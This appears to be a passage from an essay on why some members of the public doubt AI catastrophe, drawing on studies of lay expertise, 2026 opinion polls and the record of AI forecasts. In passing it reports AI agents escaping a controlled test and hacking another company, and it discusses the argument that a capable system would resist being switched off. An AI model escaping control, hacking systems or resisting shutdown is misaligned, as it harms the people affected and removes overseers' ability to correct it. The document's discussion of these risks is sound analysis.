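The episode supports Wynne's claim that a policy preference can pass for a scientific finding. It also supports Collins and Evans, because Keepin had the inside knowledge needed to show what was wrong. A lay critic might have noticed that the conclusion suited the study's funders and rightly been suspicious, but could not have shown that the model's assumptions determined its results. The same is probably true of forecasts of AI catastrophe, which also depend on their assumptions. An outsider can reasonably ask who chose those assumptions, but showing that they determine the forecast takes someone who can work through the model.

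Durant (2008), in *Accounting for expertise*, also objected that scholars such as Wynne had rejected one divide, in which experts understand and the public doesn't, but introduced another, in which lay people are reflexive and experts are not. Reflexive people notice and question their own assumptions. If lay people were reflexive by nature, their doubts would deserve respect on any subject, and a defense of lay skepticism about AI catastrophe would need no further argument.

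Wynne denied meaning this. He thinks reflexivity depends on circumstances and falls as power rises. One farmer he interviewed had a brother who worked at Sellafield and helped on the farm, while farming friends further away blamed the plant for the contamination. The farmer belonged to both groups and spoke openly about the conflict between what he suspected and what he felt able to say. Wynne says an institution in such a position can often deny the contradiction and leave other people to live with it. He also accepts that research scientists often question one another's assumptions, because they compete and move between specialisms, but scientists who speak for a public authority do so much less.

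This shows that Wynne does not think lay people are wiser by nature, but he generalises the rule about power from his own cases and offers no way to measure power or self-questioning. Some of the farmers who ruled out Chernobyl altogether as the source of contamination had little power and do not seem to have questioned themselves much. A person who doubts AI catastrophe may have thought hard about it or may be repeating a friend's joke, and we cannot tell which just from knowing that they are an outsider.

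### Patients and parents

Two other groups of non-scientists challenged medical researchers about matters they knew at first hand, with very different results. In the 1980s AIDS activists in the United States objected to the way researchers tested new drugs. Many trials gave some participants a placebo and turned away people who were taking other medicines. The activists knew that some patients, facing a fatal illness, lied about their other medicines to get into a trial, and that some participants shared their pills so that everybody would get at least some of the drug. Researchers needed to know this because a trial gives misleading results if its designers wrongly believe that participants are following instructions. The sociologist Steven Epstein studied the campaign, and Collins and Evans use his work to argue that the activists entered the scientists' discussions only after they had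 learned the language of the science. Researchers later changed how they ran some trials, including whom they admitted.

In the other case, parents in Britain became convinced that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) had caused their children's autism. A 1998 paper on 12 children had suggested a possible connection, but the journal later retracted the paper. Collins and Evans noted in 2002 that vaccination levels were falling although the alleged link had virtually no support among scientists. Large studies have since found no higher rate of autism among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated children.

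The parents were as close to their children as the activists were to the trials, and had as much at stake. Scientific vocabulary doesn't explain the difference either, since some campaigning parents learned a great deal of medical language. Such language can help a claim get heard without making it true.

The two groups differed in what they could observe. The activists made claims about how trial participants behave, and they were participants themselves or knew many. The parents made a claim about cause, which one child's history can't establish. British children receive their first dose soon after their first birthday, and parents often first notice signs of autism in the second year. Many families would therefore notice the signs after the vaccination even if the vaccine had no effect on autism. Telling cause from coincidence requires comparing large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated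 children, which parents can't do from their experience at home.

The parents could still be right about other things. A mother may know exactly when her son stopped using words he had learned, and whether the doctor listened when she said so. Wynne's point about framing also applies, since an average risk for the whole population may not answer a parent asking about one child with a particular medical history. A doctor could accept all of this and still be right to reject the claim that the vaccine caused the autism.

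The two cases are easy to sort in hindsight. Collins and Evans worry about relying on hindsight, because if people can identify the real experts only after a controversy ends, the category is useless to anyone who has to decide during it. Asking whether a person's experience could have revealed what they claim avoids this problem, because nobody needs to know who turned out to be right. In 1986 a minister could have seen that a lifetime on the fells would teach a farmer how much grass the valley held, but not how to tell Russian caesium from British.

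### What AI doubters have experience of

Like the farmers, people who doubt AI catastrophe have some basis for judging whether the institutions that address them keep promises or admit faults. Most adults have dealt with technology companies for years, as customers and often as employees of firms that buy from them. But the farmers had known one plant for decades, and some had family working inside it, while most AI doubters know the leading AI companies only through their products and the news. Wynne found that apprentices in the radioactive materials industry relied on their knowledge of their employer instead of learning radiation science. Collins and Evans observe that the same apprentices probably trusted their banks without learning economics, relying in that case on the general trust that everyone in a functioning society has. Distrust of a company known from the headlines can be reasonable,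 but it is similarly general and isn't special knowledge. A contractor who has worked for an AI company, or a resident who has negotiated with one over a data centre, has something closer to the farmers' local judgement.

Experience of institutions can count against doubt as well as for it. A British advisory committee once judged the weedkiller 2,4,5-T safe to use if farm workers took the right precautions. The workers answered that nobody could take those precautions in the conditions where they used it. They had no special knowledge of the chemical's effect on the body, but their objection was decisive because the committee's conclusion depended on an assumption about working life. The common argument that AI catastrophe won't happen because people can always switch the machine off depends on a similar assumption. Someone who has seen colleagues ignore alarms because stopping the production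 line costs money has knowledge relevant to that assumption, and this knowledge makes catastrophe more plausible.

When scientists suspect deception, they sometimes turn to outsiders, such as the stage magicians they have brought in to examine research on the paranormal and Jacques Benveniste's claim that water keeps a memory of substances once dissolved in it. Collins and Evans wonder whether the scientists were avoiding the slow work of testing the claims themselves, but they see a good case for using magicians wherever anyone suspects fraud, because magicians know how people create illusions. People who have written advertisements or lobbied for a company have similarly relevant experience for judging whether an AI company's warning is sincere.

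The farmers' advantage was greatest with the sheep, which they handled every day. Most AI doubters have much less experience of the systems in dispute. Those who use a chatbot daily are good witnesses to its everyday performance. Collins and Evans treat cars and personal computers as a special class of technology, in which the public's experience as users is part of the expertise that shapes the product, and chatbots belong in that class. But the public uses the versions that companies release, with restrictions the companies have added. Developers work with their most capable systems before the public does, and may keep some of them back. The argument for catastrophe mainly concerns systems more capable than any the public uses.

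Seeing a system perform is also different from knowing what the performance means. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask built to carry nuclear fuel, and showed the crash on television. The flask survived, and the board's chairman presented this as proof of safety. That December, American agencies crashed a remote-controlled airliner carrying a fuel designed to resist fire. The plane burned spectacularly, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Specialists thought neither conclusion followed. The electricity board had removed the wagon's wheels and the rails beyond the point of impact, either of which might have made the collision worse for the flask. The airliner had crashed more severely than planned, the fire was milder than it looked, and unburned fuel helped cool the flames at first.

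People who watch a chatbot fail at a child's puzzle, or watch a polished AI demonstration, are in much the same position as those television viewers. They see exactly what happened but may not know which features of it matter. Collins and Evans add that the viewers could not assess the train crash but seem to have found the chairman unconvincing, so they could judge him better than the test.

AI catastrophe also differs from the fallout because it has never happened. The farmers had not seen an accident like Chernobyl before either, but their knowledge carried over because the sheep and the grass had not changed. AI systems change so fast that a user's knowledge of what they can't do may be wrong within a year. The dangerous systems in the argument would also differ from today's in the respects that matter, such as how capable they are and whether they pursue goals of their own.

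This lack of experience limits the specialists too. Collins and Evans distinguish laboratory questions, which specialists can be expected to settle in time, from questions about unique historical developments, which they may never settle. Their example of the second kind is global warming, where the outcome also depends on what people decide to do. AI catastrophe fits that description. For such questions, they say, the technical side of the discussion needs both natural scientists and people who understand politics and regulation.

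Some people without professional expertise in AI work much more closely with it than most doubters do. A translator whose agency now sends her machine translations to correct knows which kinds of text the system handles badly, how much it has improved since she began, and whether the agency pays for enough time to check its output properly. Her contributory expertise in translation lets her spot errors that the customer, or an AI engineer who doesn't read the language, would miss. Customer-service staff and illustrators whose work has passed to AI can know comparable things about their own trades.

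Workers with direct experience of AI may draw opposite conclusions about the larger danger. An illustrator who wrongly believed that no machine could do her job has reason to distrust her sense of what machines will never do. A clerk who spends the day correcting a system's mistakes on invoices may find it absurd that anything like it could threaten humanity. Both are reliable about the task and period they describe, but correcting invoices doesn't show the clerk whether a more capable system would resist being switched off. Programmers who supervise AI systems through long tasks may see a system do something they had not asked for. Their reports are more relevant to the question of control, though they still describe only the systems the programmers have used.

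The comparison with the farmers therefore supports a limited kind of lay authority. People who have dealt with AI companies, or with employers who use AI, can know more than computer scientists about how those institutions behave, and people who use AI systems or correct their mistakes often know best how well the systems perform day to day. Neither kind of experience gives people special authority on how future systems will behave. A researcher should believe a bookkeeper who says that the software still gets her accounts wrong, but if she concludes that AI will never be dangerous, that forecast needs the same support as anyone else's.

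## Who doubts AI catastrophe, and what reasons do they give?

About a fifth of American adults think there is little or no risk that AI will destroy humanity, and nearly two thirds think the risk is at least moderate. Pollsters measured this skepticism more than once in the autumn of 2026, but hardly anyone has asked the skeptics for their reasons.

### How many people doubt

The most detailed count comes from an online poll of 2,064 American adults, which Public First, a London polling firm, ran for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The poll came during an unusually alarming week. Over the summer OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at its rival Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI,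 resigned and accused both firms of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of Americans polled thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In the same poll, according to the Polish news site Interia, 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. About 15% chose none of these answers. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

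Public First also polled more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across these countries and the United States, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, and between 22% and 33% saw a very small one or none, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The United States is therefore among the less doubtful countries. The French technology site Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reported that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried than the others. In France, 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk, almost the same as in the United States, but only 12.2% thought humanity's destruction almost certain.

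Politics made less difference than the arguments in Washington would suggest. In Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% of Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 chose "almost certain", as did 17% of those who voted for Kamala Harris. The gap was widest at "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. Trump called the warnings a hoax on 14 September, the second of the poll's three days, so the poll can have captured only part of any effect he had on his supporters.

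Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, told Politico that the widespread fear of AI fits the usual pattern of a technology panic, in which people have felt few of the benefits and heard many frightening stories. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that at least a third of people in every country surveyed except Spain had rarely or never used AI. Chilson expects the fear to ease as people gain experience with the technology.

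If Chilson is right, doubt should be most common where people use AI most. Spain fits, with the fewest non-users and less fear than most of the other countries. Germany doesn't, because it has as little fear as Spain but many non-users. The age differences don't fit either. Only 4.8% of French people aged 18 to 24 never use AI, compared with 22% of all French adults, yet 55.3% of them wanted a pause in its development, more than in any other age group. In the United States, a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found more concern about AI among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October. People can want a pause without expecting extinction, and young people differ from older ones in more than their use of chatbots. Still, using AI doesn't seem to have calmed young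 people as Chilson thinks it will.

### What the wording does to the figures

Whether someone counts as a doubter depends a lot on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found far more concern than Public First had two weeks earlier. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports lower figures from a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026.

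| Poll of US adults | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to become too advanced for humans to control | 63% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher, 22% very small or none |
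| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September 2026 | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned, 25% not |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

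Quinnipiac asked about concern, and a person can be concerned about something unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might well be "very concerned" about it, as most people would be about a 2% chance that their plane will crash. The same person might tell Public First that the risk is "very small". Quinnipiac would then count them as worried and Public First would count them as a doubter, although the two answers are consistent.

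On Public First's five-point scale, "moderate" is the middle answer, which people without a firm view often pick. Pollsters and newspapers counted everyone who chose it as worried. Without them, the worried share falls from 63% to 37%.

The answer options also had no probabilities attached. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, said in September that there was a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade. Someone who agreed with him could have called the risk moderate or significant. The 17% who chose "almost certain" went far beyond his warning. Some of them may believe that, but others were probably choosing the strongest answer to express alarm.

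CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and only 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So many of Quinnipiac's 73% may be thinking mainly of misuse. Someone who says that a program can't want anything could sincerely belong to that 73%.

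YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Someone who thinks AI is a real danger but ranks it fourth would not have picked it, so leaving AI out does not show that a respondent doubts the danger.

Polls in September 2026 worded the question differently, but all found that roughly a quarter of people saw little to worry about. Only 7% of Americans told Public First that there was no risk at all.

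### Did the summer's incidents change people's minds?

Doubt about AI catastrophe may have declined, but we can't tell from the polls by how much. The share of Americans who saw a serious chance that AI would destroy humanity seems to have risen from 53% to 63% in eleven months. But YouGov asked how likely the event was, while Public First asked how great the risk was. People probably find it easier to answer "moderate risk" than "somewhat likely", so the wording could account for some or all of the rise.

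Measuring change in opinion requires the same pollster to repeat the same question, as Quinnipiac has done in asking whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share answering "more harm" reached 55% in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. The share was 53% in late September, after the hacking and the resignation, so the big shift came before the summer.

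Other polls show similar but smaller shifts. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March, though the poll's margin of error was three points. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten respondents to a 2026 Bentley University and Gallup poll said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. Gallup (2026) notes that this ended two years of improving attitudes, and that young adults' attitudes had worsened the most.

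None of these repeated questions is about extinction, and people's views of AI in daily life are a poor substitute for their views on that. In the 2025 YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, though more than half of the whole sample thought AI might well destroy humanity. A person can find today's assistants useful and still fear what later ones will do. The incidents could therefore have made people more afraid of catastrophe without changing what they think of AI in daily life. But a majority already took the possibility seriously in October 2025, so the incidents did not create the fear.

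### Distrust and fear go together

Quinnipiac also found that 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. Distrust of the companies does not seem to be enough to make someone doubt the danger, since 74% had little or no trust but only a quarter said they were not concerned.

If 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival and 74% distrust the leaders, then at least 47% must be both concerned and distrustful, because the two percentages add up to 147%. At least 63% of the people who distrust the leaders are therefore concerned. The overlap is probably larger than 47% of Americans, since it would be about 54% if trust and concern were unrelated.

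Distrust of AI companies can make people either more or less worried about catastrophe. People who think a company is careless have more reason to fear what it builds, while those who think it is dishonest have reason to give its warnings less weight. The Reuters/Ipsos result, that 73% worry AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm, reflects the first kind of distrust. The Cumbrian farmers also feared an institution more because they distrusted it, but the plant at Sellafield had told them they were safe. AI companies are telling the public that it may be in danger, so distrust of their honesty can lead to doubt.

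Public First measured something close to that second kind of distrust. It asked whether people in the industry who warn that AI could kill everyone believe it, or say it as marketing to make their products seem more powerful. About half of Americans thought the warnings were sincere, and 26% thought they were marketing. In France the figures were 49.2% and 25.4%, and in all six countries more people chose sincerity than marketing. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls those who suspect a marketing stunt "a loud minority".

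Roughly three times as many Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies as think the warnings are a sales pitch. The figures come from different polls, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Many people evidently distrust the executives and still believe their warnings. This is reasonable, since a listener might think that a boss who admits his product could kill people is telling the truth, and that he is reckless to keep building it.

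Distrust may still play a part in doubt. Quinnipiac's totals are compatible with every unconcerned person distrusting the companies, and also with hardly any of them doing so. Some people may be unconcerned because they trust the companies to keep AI safe. A researcher who assumed that all doubters distrusted the companies would misread these people, and the published totals can't show how many there are.

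### What doubters say

Public First's question about sincerity comes closer than any other in these polls to asking for a reason, but Public First asked everyone, not only the doubters, and about a quarter of Americans chose neither answer. The reports also disagree about whom the question concerned. The Express Tribune refers to "AI leaders", but Clubic and Digi24 refer to the staff of AI laboratories. The difference matters because an executive who issues a warning still has a product to sell, while Coxon had just given up his job. Coxon insisted that his post was not a marketing ploy, but Interia notes that some commentators were not convinced.

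Suspicion that the warnings are marketing varies by age and politics. In France, 34.2% of people aged 25 to 34 called them marketing, compared with 25.4% nationally. In the United States, Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to say so. The share of Americans who suspect marketing (26%) is similar to the share who see little risk (22%), but the polls do not show that these are the same people.

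Public figures have given fuller reasons. Trump compared the warnings to those about global warming, which he said had predicted that everyone would die of extreme heat. He was arguing from failed predictions, though he misstated what climate scientists predicted. Max Junestrand, who runs the AI firm Legora, said much of the talk about the summer's hacking incidents was marketing that exaggerated what the systems could do. The French company Mistral accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using the incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it is meant to control.

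These reasons match those commonly attributed to lay doubters, but a president and two AI companies don't represent the public. Legora and Mistral also compete for customers and investors, so a listener who discounts Anthropic's warnings because it has something to sell has the same reason to discount their denials. We don't know how many ordinary doubters share any of these reasons and how many simply find the idea far-fetched.

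For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers to open questions between 23 March and 3 April 2026. Analysts transcribed and sorted the answers, and found widespread concern among people who were using AI and could see its potential. Open questions could bring out reasons that no pollster had thought to list. But the first question was how people felt about AI in general, and the interviews took place before the summer, so they offer little on why someone might reject the warnings about extinction.

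Open conversation can also reveal views that a fixed scale misses. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which robots kill nearly everybody, and said that people relate to it. "I don't know where it's going to land," he added. He might have answered "moderate" to Public First or given no opinion. Either answer would have hidden his main worry and his uncertainty about the rest. Learning the idea of AI catastrophe from a film also doesn't mean he thinks it is impossible.

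*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value*, a German study, compared how 1,110 lay people and 119 academic AI experts rated 71 statements about what AI might do for likelihood, risk and usefulness. The lay people thought the developments less likely than the experts did, but also riskier. People can therefore doubt what AI will be able to do and still worry about it. However, the statements covered everything from medical care to warfare, and the ratings show where the two groups differ, not how either would defend its view.

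The polls provide less evidence about the denial that catastrophe is near than about the other four denials set out earlier. None of the September polls in the table included a question about when a catastrophe might come, so they can't be used to estimate how many doubters think the danger is real but remote.

Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans wanted the law to make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Since 25% were unconcerned about human survival and 14% did not support the standards, at least 11% must have been unconcerned and in favour of the standards. That is at least two in five of the doubters, so a government that took doubt about extinction for opposition to regulation would misunderstand a large part of them.

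Without a mental-models study of AI catastrophe, the reasons of the 22% are largely guesswork. Some may have heard the argument that a capable system would resist being switched off and rejected it for a reason they could explain, while others may never have heard it.

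## Do past hype cycles and failed predictions justify the doubt?

The long record of failed predictions about AI is a good reason to doubt any particular date and anyone who sounds certain, but a poor reason to conclude that AI catastrophe will never happen. This record was a better reason for doubt in autumn 2025 than it is at the end of 2026, because AI progress has since outrun most forecasts, including some that critics dismissed as hype.

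### Sixty years of missed dates

Most people can't assess the argument about loss of control, but they can tell whether earlier claims about AI came true. A doubter might say that clever people have been predicting human-level machines since the 1960s, that the dates keep passing, and that warnings of catastrophe depend on the same prediction finally coming true. The last point is largely correct, because loss of control requires systems much more capable than today's.

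Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 machines still could not do ordinary work such as cleaning a kitchen. Disappointments like this twice led governments and companies to cut funding, and researchers call these slumps AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of the field had had the impact its founders promised, and Britain stopped funding most of its AI research. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to jobs such as diagnosing faults. These programs were expensive to keep up to date, and the market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

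In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read scans better than they could. Hospitals still hire radiologists, and Hinton has since said that he was thinking only of reading images and that he got the timing wrong but not the direction. His mistaken prediction is especially useful to doubters because he is now one of the best-known scientists warning of AI catastrophe.

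OpenAI came close to raising a false alarm about danger with GPT-2, a program that wrote passages of text. In February 2019 it declined to release the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and nothing dramatic followed. The company had described the delay as an experiment in cautious publishing, so it hadn't predicted a disaster. But headlines called the program too dangerous to release, and anyone who remembers them has seen a warning about AI that didn't come true.

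Driverless cars are probably the best-known broken promise. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that a million driverless Tesla taxis would be on the roads in 2020. Neither happened. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a running tally of loud public predictions. Of the five with a verdict by early September, only the forecast that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses were Hinton's forecast, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic head Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

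Some of these forecasts were late rather than false. By 2025, Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless taxi rides a week. In January 2026, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic later gave a lower figure, over 80% of the code it merged in May. Amodei's forecast was about code in general and missed its deadline, but within months it was nearly right for his own company.

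Since 1995 the consultancy Gartner has drawn a curve called the hype cycle, in which expectations for a new technology soar, crash and then recover as people find out what it is good for. Some technologies never recover, though, and a crash alone doesn't show which ones will. Internet shares did turn out to be overpriced when they collapsed in 2000, but people who had dismissed online shopping as a fad were still wrong. Someone who has watched companies oversell AI has good reason to say that they exaggerate, but much weaker reason to say that the technology won't work.

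### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts can also be too cautious. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would match human abilities. She considered how much computing power that might take, based partly on comparisons with the brain, and when companies could afford it. Her estimate centred on the 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander judged that most of her assumptions had held up but that her date was about twenty years too late. Nobody can yet check whether he is right about the date, and he helped write a scenario with a much earlier one.

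Forecasts of measurable results are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. It compared its panel's answers with later results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Todd (2026) graded his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research during 2027, and one of the two endings is human extinction.

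| Forecaster | Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, late 2025 | Best score in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Median expert, spring 2026 | Longest software task, in skilled human time, that an AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Todd | Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
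| Superforecasters | Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI will solve an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
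| *AI 2027* | Leading AI company's annual revenue rate in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Only the forecast about fixing software faults predicted faster progress than occurred. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the new model scored 33%, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. However, that result is based on very few problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had 15, of which the new model solved five and earlier models had together solved three.

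Todd also has a stake in the answer. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that steers people towards careers in reducing AI risk, and in March 2025 he argued publicly that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He did admit to his own misses, and that one forecast of company revenue may prove too high. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had been slowest, that experts had done better but were still too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too fast. He wrote that it would have worked quite well to take whatever the leaders promised within six months and allow six to 18 months for it. On that evidence, listeners should add time to the companies' dates rather than ignore them.

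The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress comes mainly from 2026, because the forecasts for 2025 were wrong in both directions. The median predictions in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were about right on two tests and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skill. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. Another forecaster, reviewing the year for the blog Planned Obsolescence, had somewhat overestimated benchmark results and far underestimated revenue.

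*AI 2027* is the best-known AI catastrophe scenario that gives dates, and assessments of its timeline have changed within a year. When its authors graded their 2025 predictions in February 2026, they found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. According to Observer, they moved the likely arrival of AGI, broadly defined as AI that surpasses people at most mental work, to between 2029 and 2032. By October, Todd was able to cite later estimates of 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Then on 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned to 2027 as the likely year in which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

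Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the AI-driven part of the speed-up five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated the chance of such a speed-up at below 4%, even with the most aggressive version of their model.

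Outsiders can't check much of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Doubters can also fairly point out that the same forecasters moved their date later and then earlier within ten months. But the forecasters never presented 2027 as certain. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that they had accepted a less likely story in exchange for detail. Kokotajlo's earlier record is good. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says his 2021 forecast of the next five years got most things right, and two of the misses it lists are events that happened sooner than he expected.

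Users of the forecasting website Metaculus have moved the other way. In February 2025 their median answer to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was October 2027. By the end of August it was April 2027, two months later it was October 2027 again, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. The date had therefore receded by ten months in 17 months, during a period when AI beat most expectations. The wording of the question may explain part of this, because a single system has to pass several fixed tests, including learning an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, that companies have little commercial reason to care about. Even so, the complaint that the date keeps moving away has a real basis.

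### What a chatbot shows its user

Many people know AI as a chatbot that writes a good letter and then gets a simple fact wrong. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, asks only one thing of people who expect an upheaval: "observe the world around you". Futurism contrasts executives who talk of utopia or apocalypse with a public that uses today's consumer tools.

Recent evidence gives doubters plenty of support. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, a feature for shopping inside ChatGPT, gave underwhelming results in a trial with Walmart, and few people adopted the AI browsers that OpenAI and Perplexity released in 2025. In METR's randomised trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI coding tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. Todd emphasises speed but agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment.

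Over the same period, the most capable systems did things that hardly anyone had forecast. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, though Todd warns that formal validation could take years. In October the company published a large batch of further results. The newsletter writer Zvi counted solutions to 90 of the top 500 open math problems among them (*AI #189*). In late November he reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check line by line (*AI #196*). That is one commentator's account, and mathematicians will want to confirm that the formal version states the problem correctly.

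The length of software task that the best tested model could complete half the time rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes during 2025, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). In security, OpenAI's agents carried out a hack over the summer.

Everyday use reveals little of these abilities, partly because everyday questions are too easy. Transformer cites a report that OpenAI found improvements to its models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, since older models could already handle requests such as suggesting a film. Companies also use far more computing power on hard problems than on casual chats. OpenAI allowed an average of three hours per question for its October results, according to Zvi.

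People also misjudge AI because they are used to judging one another. Human abilities tend to go together, so a person who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill. An AI system may do the first and fail at the second, so a silly mistake is weaker evidence of its limits than the same mistake by a person would be.

Firms can take decades to gain much from a new technology. American factories began buying electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the big rise in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt factories around the new machines. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers were adding so little to measured productivity. Modest gains from AI in 2026 therefore reflect how well firms are using it so far, and are weak evidence about what it can do.

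The results in mathematics and software are limited in a way that favours the doubter, however, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train a system on huge numbers of attempts at a proof or program and reward the ones that work. The argument for loss of control depends on abilities such as negotiating, winning political influence and running a secret project, which can't be checked so quickly. For the same reason, METR thought its measure of Anthropic's progress might exaggerate the real improvement. It also gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Its own trial had shown how badly people judge their speed with AI.

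### What ten failures imply

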